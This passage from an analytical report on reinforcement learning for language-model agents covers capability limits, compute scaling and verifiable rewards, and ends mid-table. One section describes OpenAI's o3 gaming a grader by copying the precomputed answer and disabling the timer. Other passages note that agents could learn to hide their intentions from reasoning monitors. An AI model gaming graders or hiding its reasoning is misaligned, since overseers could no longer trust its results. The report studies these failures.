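Cheng and colleagues also sorted 16 answers per question by strategy. The RL model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, against 3.24 for the base model), yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. Some of these strategies may not be new, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Their mathematical model assumes that RL only changes how often existing strategies are chosen, and it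 can produce both wider and narrower reach.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examined the single-attempt gains that developers advertise by comparing 20 released RL models with the reasoning models they were trained from (the base models). Under tight limits on answer length, most of the change came from whether the model finished in time. On problems where RL helped at a limit of 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 68% and the base models 44%, but the base models scored 80% when allowed 64,000 tokens. When the models had enough room to finish, the gain came from being right more often on problems both could solve. Problems that the base model got wrong in all eight of its attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. This test should overcount new abilities, because a model can fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve. Of 144 physics problems that only an RL model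 had solved, 3.5% still appeared to show a new ability after resampling or a reading of the solutions.

### Experiments with known starting points

Outsiders, and perhaps even the company that built it, don't know everything a commercial model saw in pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch. Each had 100 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. The researchers then applied RL to problems in one of four ranges of difficulty and measured pass@128, counting an answer as correct only if every step and the final result were right.

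On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, as the sharpening account predicts. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points on those problems and on problems of up to 20 operations. RL on problems far beyond the model's range did not produce such gains. These findings would reconcile Yue's crossing curves with ProRL's puzzle results, because pretraining covers mathematics benchmarks well but not unusual puzzles.

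RL still depended on what the model had seen in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues moved the same arithmetic into a new setting, with different objects and wording. RL could not carry the skill over when the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but it could at 1%, even though those examples were only two-operation problems. Mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on data closer to the RL tasks, also helped. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

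Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used a similar design but found less support for the idea that RL creates new abilities. They trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic in an invented number system. One worked forwards from the start, one worked backwards from the result, and one used a random mixture of the two methods. Each method suits a different type of problem. All three versions scored about 80% before RL. After RL on longer problems, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the model trained on both methods passed 95% by learning when to use each. Neither single-method model discovered the other method, although using it would have increased the model's reward.

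The best evidence that RL can create a new ability comes from Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by coloured tape. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for the game, so that no solution could have appeared in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 100 test problems in one family, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL with a pass-or-fail reward did not help, because every attempt failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still almost never produced a complete solution, so they switched back to pass or fail. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family.

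The base model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was very probably below 0.03%. RL raised it to nearly 100%, which is hard to describe as making the model more reliable at something it could already do. But the result required a grader that could score incomplete programs and researchers who knew when to change the reward, and few real tasks have both.

### Agents

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether the answer differs for agents, whose next step often depends on what the last one found. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool, either with RL or by imitating constructed expert examples, using the same 200 questions for both. Each model then made 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of search.

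| Type of question (100 each) | Base model solved | After imitation | After RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL enlarges what agents can do, but their results support this only weakly. In mathematics, where they expected no effect, there were three gains and three losses. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. Their evidence that RL outperforms imitation is stronger. On the dependent searches, the RL model solved nine questions that the imitating model missed, while the imitating model solved one that the RL model missed.

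However, imitation does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same mathematics dataset, once by imitation and once by RL. Imitation kept or widened that range on all six tests, while RL narrowed it on four. On Minerva, the RL model scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% to 36.0%), but the imitation-trained model scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%). Imitating a few hundred constructed trajectories evidently works much less well than imitating a large collection of worked solutions.

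*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* adds support for the agent case. RL agents stayed ahead of their base models as k grew on programming, tool-use, database and game tasks, though the lead shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the agents had fewer turns. When both models were put in identical situations, the RL model chose the better next action in only 46.8% of programming situations, but in 67.3% of those that followed a planted error. Its individual actions were mostly ones the base model might well have taken, but it was far more likely than the base model to produce whole successful attempts from start to finish. That comparison concerns the exact wording of an attempt, and the base model could have succeeded with different wording. Still, it suggests how an agent can reach new results without taking any single unfamiliar action.

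### What counts as having an ability

When k is large, a model may reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, and the RL model for four of six. Guessing does not explain the crossing curves, though the AIME check is very small. Guessing matters less in programming, because a guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

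A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that pass@k therefore approaches 100% for any task as k grows, so every model can do everything with unlimited attempts. Saying that a model "cannot" do a task has to mean that it does not do it within some number of attempts chosen by researchers.

Whether a rare ability is useful to an agent depends on the task. If an ability shows up once in 10,000 attempts, an agent needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of one success, and a reliable way to recognise that success. A bug-fixing agent with a good set of tests might use such an ability if each attempt took little time and compute. An agent that transfers money or sends a letter gets one attempt, so it has no practical use for an ability that rare. For those jobs, sharpening, which makes an existing ability more reliable, is a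 gain in capability by any standard a user would care about.

Sharpening also compounds over long tasks. If an agent's accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from about 1 in 38,000 to more than 1 in 3. The agent could already perform each step, but it can now do a job that it would otherwise almost never have completed.

The same ambiguity applies to new combinations of old skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player uses given numbers to reach a target, and found that RL taught models to combine familiar sub-calculations in ways that did not appear in training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter model with RL on chains of two problems raised its accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, RL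 strengthened separate mathematical skills but did not improve performance on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials.

A combination of known skills should count as new if the base model does not find it within a realistic number of attempts. Excluding all combinations would be odd, since every computer program combines known instructions and most proofs combine known techniques. The combinations needed for Zhang and colleagues' longer problems count as new by this test. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, the missing method was a different kind of novelty, a way of working that the model had not been taught, and RL did not produce it.

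### What a new proof would show

Suppose that 10,000 agents, all running an RL-trained model, took four days to find a proof that had eluded human mathematicians, and a proof checker confirmed it. Any limit the base model sets on RL would then have to lie beyond what people had achieved, which would rule out one pessimistic reading of the sharpening evidence. The dispute would remain open, because such a limit could still exist.

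It would be much harder to say what RL had contributed. The agents in this example work for a combined 110 years or so. A search this large, with a proof checker to reject failures, can make even a rare ability usable, so it might succeed whether RL had given the model new abilities or only sharpened existing ones. The software that divided the work among the agents would also have contributed, as would whatever mathematics the model learned in pretraining.

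To measure how much RL contributed to the proof, researchers would need to repeat the run with the same pretrained model before RL, using the same tools, agents and computing time. That model would probably fail, because a model that makes a mistake in one of every ten steps is unlikely to get through a long proof. But its failure would show only that RL was necessary for the proof, not whether RL gave the model new mathematical ideas or made it reliable enough to complete the proof with ideas it already had.

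## What reinforcement learning costs and how its returns scale

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains agents on attempts at tasks, which are expensive to run, whether it creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. An agent may produce 100,000 tokens while fixing a bug, yet the only training signal may be a single pass or fail. If each further gain takes many times more attempts than the last, cost will limit agents even where RL works.

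### The information in one score

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent passes a task with probability p, its score carries on average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides, on average, 1 bit of information when 50% of attempts pass, 0.81 bits when 25% pass, and only 0.14 bits when 2% pass, because an expected result provides little information.

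In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (AIGI, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares RL with pretraining on this basis. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. By that estimate, 100,000 tokens provide 300,000 bits, about two million times as much as a bug-fixing attempt with a 2% chance of passing. Ord himself puts the gap at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times, depending mainly on the length of the attempts.

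Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, made a related argument in 2025 about the pass rate, p. A learner that is shown the correct answer gains −log₂ p bits, so it learns most when it was least likely to find the answer itself. A pass/fail score is nearly useless then. The table compares the information gained each way for a one-token answer.

| Chance of a correct answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass/fail score |
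|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 2% | 5.6 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The score is the more informative of the two only when the pass rate is above 50%. Patel says each tenfold improvement in the pass rate tends to take a similar amount of compute, so a model trained by RL from scratch would spend nearly all its training in the top rows.

Both arguments give upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord acknowledges that these limits may matter less than they seem to, because the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth very little, while news of success or failure is nearly always relevant. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops this reply, arguing that pretraining supplies a great many bits about the wrong objective, predicting text, while RL supplies a few about the right one.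 It adds that RL often produces strong gains within ten updates, which pretraining never does. It also accepts Patel's point about starting from scratch, since a few bits are enough to adjust a model that can nearly do a task but far too few to teach it a language.

The reply is better at explaining why RL works at all than how much it will cost. It gives no measurements of its own and overstates how clean RL's signal is. A policy gradient also reinforces the irrelevant tokens in a successful attempt, and those changes cancel out only on average, over many attempts.

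### Forty steps and one score

Credit assignment means working out which actions caused a result. Suppose a bug fix takes 40 steps, and opening the right file at step 6 decided the outcome. GRPO gives all 40 steps the same advantage, so the update for step 6 is mixed with updates for 39 steps that had no effect on the result.

Comparing attempts can show which steps helped, but it takes many attempts. If opening a particular file early raises the chance of passing from 20% to 30%, random variation would hide the difference in a group of eight attempts. The 10-percentage-point gap would be twice its standard error only after about 150 attempts that open the file early and 150 that don't. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, measuring the effect of this one step would take about 30 million tokens.

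Opening the right file early helps on thousands of tasks, and the small changes from training on each one add up, so training does not have to establish separately that it helped each time. But longer tasks make it harder to identify which steps helped, because each score is spread over more tokens and more steps could have contributed to it.

### The S-shaped curve

How much improvement a given amount of RL buys is a question for experiment. In the largest published study, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

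R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B is the slope, which determines how abruptly the pass rate rises. In the longest run, the fitted slope was 1.7, which implies the following returns.

| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Share of the total gain |
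|---|---|
| Half | 24% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 2 times | 76% |
| 4 times | 91% |
| 8 times | 97% |

The first doubling after the midpoint adds 26% of the total gain, the second adds 15%, and the third adds 6%.

This run used 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the second half. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5%. Such predictions let developers compare methods in short runs before paying for a long one. The method that improves fastest at first can have a lower ceiling than the others.

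The ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it, and a much larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Each run reused the same problems, so new ones might have raised the ceiling further. The study covered single answers to mathematics and programming problems and did not test agents that act over many turns.

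Researchers usually fit pretraining with a power law, in which each doubling of compute shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor. The S-curve behaves the same way well past its midpoint, where a slope of 1.7 means that each doubling leaves about 31% of the gap to the ceiling. But the S-curve gave a more stable estimate of the ceiling from early results. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, it put the ceiling at 100% if they left out the first 1,500 hours and at 74% if they left out the first 5,000. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times. Different measurements partly explain why pretraining and reinforcement learning follow different curves. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so it has to flatten eventually, while researchers judge pretraining by the model's prediction error, which can keep falling without such a visible stop.

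Early results do not always show whether a ceiling is near. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of their training runs: an S-curve, and a curve with no ceiling that rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of compute. Both fitted almost perfectly. The researchers then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, but the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions for individual programming and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics. Meta has reported steady gains with no sign of a ceiling for its Muse Spark model, but these were in training scores, and such gains also fit an S-curve that has not yet started to level off.

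### More problems or more attempts

A developer with a fixed budget must decide how to spend it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the total number of attempts as a product:

C = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

With a budget of a million attempts and 32 problems per update, a developer could have the model make eight attempts at each problem, which allows about 4,000 updates, or 512 attempts at each, which allows about 64. More attempts per problem make the comparisons between them less noisy but leave fewer updates for the model to learn from.

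The researchers used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test such plans on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget, then levelled off. On easy problems, which the main model solved 30% to 60% of the time before RL, it levelled off at around 512, and 2,048 attempts did no better. On hard problems, which the model solved at most once in 16 attempts, the best number was lower. With many attempts per problem, much of the compute went to problems that the model never solved, so more frequent updates on the solvable ones worked better.

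On easy problems, extra attempts mainly made the model more consistent, while on hard ones they helped it find rare solutions. They also reduced interference, in which learning one problem undoes progress on another. The number of different problems per update mattered less. On the easy set, changing it moved the final score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for changing the number of attempts. But the total number of training problems did matter. With 500 instead of 6,000, the best number of attempts levelled off at 256, and going to 512 made results worse through overfitting. More compute therefore cannot fully replace more tasks, which cost money to build.

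Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, points out that updating the weights and grading the attempts use compute too. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same compute budget allows fewer attempts or updates.

### RL's share of training compute

Khatri and colleagues put the RL run for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They report that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, with a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied, the coding-tool maker Cursor disclosed that it used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. This one product is not enough to support the post's claim that RL compute now exceeds pretraining compute at frontier laboratories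 in general, especially since the ratio is easy to reach with a small base model.

Counting arithmetic operations understates the cost of RL, because chips spend much of their time during RL generating text one token at a time, which leaves much of their capacity idle. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that RL uses 5% to 20% of a chip's capacity and pretraining uses 15% to 35%. At the midpoints of those ranges, RL that performs a third of a model's training operations would take half of the chip time.

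Two papers examine what share of training compute should go to RL. In a synthetic chess setting, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pretraining was the better use of a small budget and that RL's best share grew with the total. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) found that RL's best share rises and then falls as the budget grows, with pretraining always taking the most. Both results come from systems far simpler than a commercial agent, so they don't settle whether RL's share should keep growing at large budgets.

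Figures published in December 2026 give a better view of what the extra compute bought. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, does not depend on RL. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, something after pretraining must account for the difference. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

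| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model, which explains why the losses in the first three rows are nearly identical. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o, mostly through a large increase in pretraining, while o1 gained 15.5 and o3 gained 22 without such an increase. RL was therefore highly worthwhile at this stage, although part of the gain came from the longer reasoning it made possible. Its returns may also have been diminishing, since the first round of RL added 15.5 points and more than ten times as much RL compute added only another 6.5.

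### The slowdown forecast

Companies could at first afford huge increases in the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) because they had started with so little. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord predicts that such increases will soon become impractical. Using OpenAI's published results, Ord estimates that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers.

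R1-Zero's 3.75% makes the mechanism clear. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and multiplies RL compute by ten at each step.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 1.04 | – |
| 0.375 | 1.38 | 1.3 times |
| 3.75 | 4.75 | 3.5 times |
| 37.5 | 38.5 | 8.1 times |

If each tenfold increase in RL compute brings a similar gain, the first increase raises total training compute by one-third, and the third increase multiplies it by eight. Once RL makes up most of the total, it can grow only as fast as the company's whole training budget. Progress should then slow, unless developers find methods that need less compute or rely more on long reasoning, which makes every use of the model more expensive.

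Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that an expensive new ability may not stay expensive for long, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability has been falling fast. It also cautions that the data on RL scaling are thin.

Overall progress had not slowed by late 2026. METR's doubling time for the length of agents' tasks fell from seven months in October 2025, when Ord wrote about RL's inefficiency, to about 3.6 months by November 2026. An earlier acceleration is weaker evidence. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration coming roughly when laboratories turned to RL. But Ord's account also predicts rapid gains in that period, because RL compute was still cheap to multiply.

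Training budgets had grown less than many people assumed. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, adds that the figure covers RL as well as pretraining. A reply there points out that because the claim covers only "most" models, Anthropic's largest may have used more.

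None of this shows that returns to RL compute have stopped diminishing, because other things improved as well. Kaplan's figures include an unreleased model from November 2026 with a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and a clear lead in capability, so pretraining was contributing again. Longer reasoning also helped. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. This supports Ord's view that gains now depend heavily on compute at the time of use, but it also means developers need not run RL on tasks of that length. The forecast of slower progress has so far been wrong, but the limited evidence still fits its premise that each further gain from RL alone takes more compute.

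### Getting more from each attempt

Developers can also make RL more efficient by getting more information from each attempt. The simplest way is to give partial credit. A grader that reports how many of ten tests passed can give 11 different scores, which carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. The actual figure is lower because tests tend to pass or fail together. Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits even from a very finely graded reward. Partial credit matters most when pass-or-fail grading provides no information, as in the Manufactoria experiment. However, it also gives an agent more opportunities for reward hacking, which means earning points without doing the task.

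Learned value estimates address credit assignment. As in PPO, a second model predicts, partway through an attempt, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and each step gets credit for the change in that prediction. For example, the estimate might start at 0.25, rise to 0.45 when the agent opens the right file, fall to 0.10 after a faulty edit, and end at 0 when the tests fail. Opening the file gets +0.20, the edit −0.35, and the remaining steps −0.10 in total. These add up to −0.25, the difference between the final result and the starting estimate. Without the intermediate estimates, every step would get −0.25.

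The value model learns from earlier attempts, so its estimates are only as good as what those attempts taught it. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* states that value functions have performed poorly for language models and done worse than simpler methods like GRPO. Khatri and colleagues describe an exception, VAPO, which trains its value model before RL begins and adjusts the calculation to the length of the answer. VAPO outperformed GRPO on long reasoning, so value functions may have performed poorly more because their estimates were bad than because the idea is flawed.

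Written reflection uses information that the score leaves out. A failed test often prints the line where the program stopped and the value it produced, which may be far more useful for finding the bug than the word "fail". In Experiential RL, a method from February 2026, the agent reads such feedback, writes a note about what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. Training then reinforces successful second attempts and teaches the model to produce them without the note. The method depends on a correct diagnosis. If the model blames the wrong function, the second attempt doubles the compute and may fail for the same reason as the first.

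## Which tasks can be rewarded

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a grader to score each attempt. Good tests can grade a bug fix, but much of the work people want agents to do, such as planning a business or choosing a research project, has no comparable grader. If RL drives progress and works only where results are easy to check, agents will become extremely good at mathematics and programming but lag behind people in most other jobs.

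### What makes a task verifiable

A task is verifiable if someone can check its result quickly, cheaply and accurately. Most tasks fall somewhere between fully verifiable and not verifiable at all, and four properties determine how well a task suits RL:

- Speed is the time between the end of an attempt and its score.
- Cost is the compute, money and working time that each score takes.
- Accuracy is how often the score is right for ordinary attempts.
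- Resistance to reward hacking is how often the score is still right after training has pushed the agent towards whatever earns a high score.

Accuracy and resistance are separate because RL can tolerate random errors. Suppose a set of tests passes 95% of correct fixes and, at random, 5% of wrong ones. If an agent fixes 2% of bugs, its average score is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068, and 72% of the attempts that pass are wrong. Even so, the average score for any true success rate p is 0.05 + 0.90p, so the agent can raise it only by fixing more bugs. No particular behaviour makes a wrong fix more likely to pass, so the effects of these errors on training cancel out over many attempts. Training takes longer, but it still pushes the agent towards fixing more bugs.

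An error the agent can exploit does much more damage. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth uses a trick that always passes. Under GRPO, the trick gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a genuine solution would, and training makes it more common. A flaw that affected one attempt in a thousand at the start can affect most of them by the end, so a grader's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

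The table gives rough placements for five tasks.

| Task | Speed | Cost of each check | Accuracy | Resistance to reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | Seconds to minutes | Almost nothing | Nearly perfect for the statement as written | High |
| A bug fix with tests | Minutes | Low | Good for behaviour the tests cover | Moderate |
| A slide deck | Minutes to an hour | Low for a model, moderate for a person | Fair, since reviewers disagree | Low |
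| A choice of research direction | Months to years | High | Poor, since luck matters and nobody sees how the alternatives would have gone | Low for a reviewer's opinion, higher for eventual results |
| A year-long business plan | A year | Very high | Poor, since one plan gives one noisy result | Low for a reviewer's opinion, higher for eventual profit |

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A person or a model first has to translate the theorem from ordinary mathematics, and checking the proof doesn't catch mistakes in that translation. In Lean's main mathematical library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, so a carelessly worded theorem can be true only because of that convention. An agent can then prove the theorem as written without solving the intended problem.

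The business plan is at the other extreme. Li, Wang and colleagues used 24,000 attempts to train their bug-fixing agent. Trying that many year-long plans would take 24,000 company-years, and each result would depend partly on competitors, interest rates and luck. A developer could instead ask an expert to score each written plan, which takes perhaps an hour. This check is far faster and cheaper, but it is easier to fool, because persuasive writing raises the expert's score without raising the profit. Developers who want to train agents on slow tasks constantly face this trade-off. They can usually find a quick substitute for the real outcome, but the agent then learns to do well on the substitute.

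### Programs, rubrics and people as graders

A program can grade an attempt by running it or by comparing it with a known answer. Programs are fast and consistent, but they check only what somebody thought to check. If the test for the misc.py bug tries a single list of three items, code that works only for lists of three items will pass. Tests can also be too strict. A test that requires the exact wording of an error message will fail a correct fix that words it differently, and training then discourages good work. Loose tests are more dangerous than strict ones because agents can exploit them.

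To score a slide deck or legal memo, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and have a language model check which criteria the work meets. A ten-point rubric for a deck might give 3 points for correct revenue figures, 1 for a title on every slide, 2 for staying under 12 slides and 4 for a recommendation that follows from the data. A deck whose recommendation doesn't follow from the data can still score 6, or 10 if the grading model awards the last 4 points because the recommendation sounds confident.

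A rubric can fail because it omits something that matters or because the model grading with it misjudges an item. The second problem gets worse as agents improve, because a grader no more capable than the agent will miss the agent's subtler mistakes.

Human graders can judge qualities that nobody has managed to define in writing. But they are slow and expensive, they disagree with one another, and their preferences may differ from what the developer wanted to measure. In a 2026 New York Times quiz, readers chose AI-generated text over passages by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half of the time. This could mean that models write as well as celebrated novelists, or that short, smooth passages do well in a quiz. In either case, an agent trained on those votes would learn to write passages that quiz readers choose.

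### An agent that found the answer in the grader

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a clear case of reward hacking in a coding environment. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up code for a graphics chip without changing the results. The grader calculated the correct answer, compared it with the output of o3's code and timed the run.

o3 wrote a program that searched the functions then running on the computer, found the answer the grader had already computed, and returned it instead of computing the answer faster. The program also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish. The output was correct and the measured time was very short, so the attempt was excellent by both of the grader's standards.

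The trick worked because the grader and the code it was scoring ran in the same process. Running them separately would prevent it, though an agent that can write arbitrary programs may find other ways to cheat the grader. This happened in a test of a finished model, but the same attempt would have earned a high reward during training.

Developers can also catch cheating that tests miss by reviewing how an agent worked. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, it had an AI review the model's reasoning, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that this turned up many cases of cheating. If developers make such a review part of the reward, however, an agent may learn to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, so the review works best as an independent check.

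### Where progress sped up

If agents improve only where results can be checked, progress should have sped up on checkable tasks, but not on others, when companies turned to RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the first half of this prediction on four measures: Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks; METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time; an index of several mathematics benchmarks; and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

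Epoch's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so they fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date and measured its error over the next six months. They then added one more result and repeated the process.

On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for models that reason before answering and one for models that do not. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts, with no sign of a speed-up.

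This is strong evidence that progress accelerated in mathematics and programming, where the three measures are concentrated. RL is a plausible cause, but Epoch AI notes that at about the same time companies also began using much more compute to answer each question, so the data cannot isolate the effect of RL. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 in its own index and to October 2024 in METR's horizons. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, which fits the second date better than the first.

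WeirdML V2 can be graded automatically, by a program that counts how many examples the model's code classifies correctly. Poor grading therefore cannot explain why it showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that the cause may be its unusual conditions, since models get five attempts and no outside tools, and recent RL has not focused on such tasks. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real speed-up could have gone undetected. If Epoch's explanation is right, an accurate grader is not enough for rapid progress, and developers also have to train models on similar tasks.

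None of the four measures covers work that is hard to check, so the study doesn't show whether progress on such work also sped up. Epoch's researchers say only that it may not have.

### METR's tests of judgement

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covered both kinds of work. The doubling time of 3.6 months comes from its tasks with checkable answers. On those tasks, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

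METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

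These results show that models are weak at the tasks, but they may still be improving. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" on designing evaluations. By November it rated the newest ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Two ratings on such a coarse scale aren't enough to calculate a doubling time to compare with 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) points out that METR used few tasks of this kind, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

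The figures for checkable tasks also have weaknesses, because most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A consistent error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, a possible bias that remains untested.

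The evidence therefore shows more clearly how fast models are improving at checkable work than how good they are at it. On judgement, models are clearly below people on METR's tasks, but their rate of improvement is unknown.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult, such as vague instructions and large codebases shaped by old decisions. The companies' records of their own agents cover these difficulties better. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI post of the same name, published in November, estimated how often agents finish research tasks without human help.

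EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates for two bands of task length, measured in estimated human working time. These rates are enough to estimate roughly the length of task that agents could complete half the time. METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. In October, the odds were 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, for the first band and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, for the second. If the middle of the first band is taken as 2.8 hours and the middle of the second as 5.7 hours, each doubling of length multiplied the odds by about 0.63. Extending this trend to odds of 1 (50% success) and 4 (80% success) gives the last two rows of the table.

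| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
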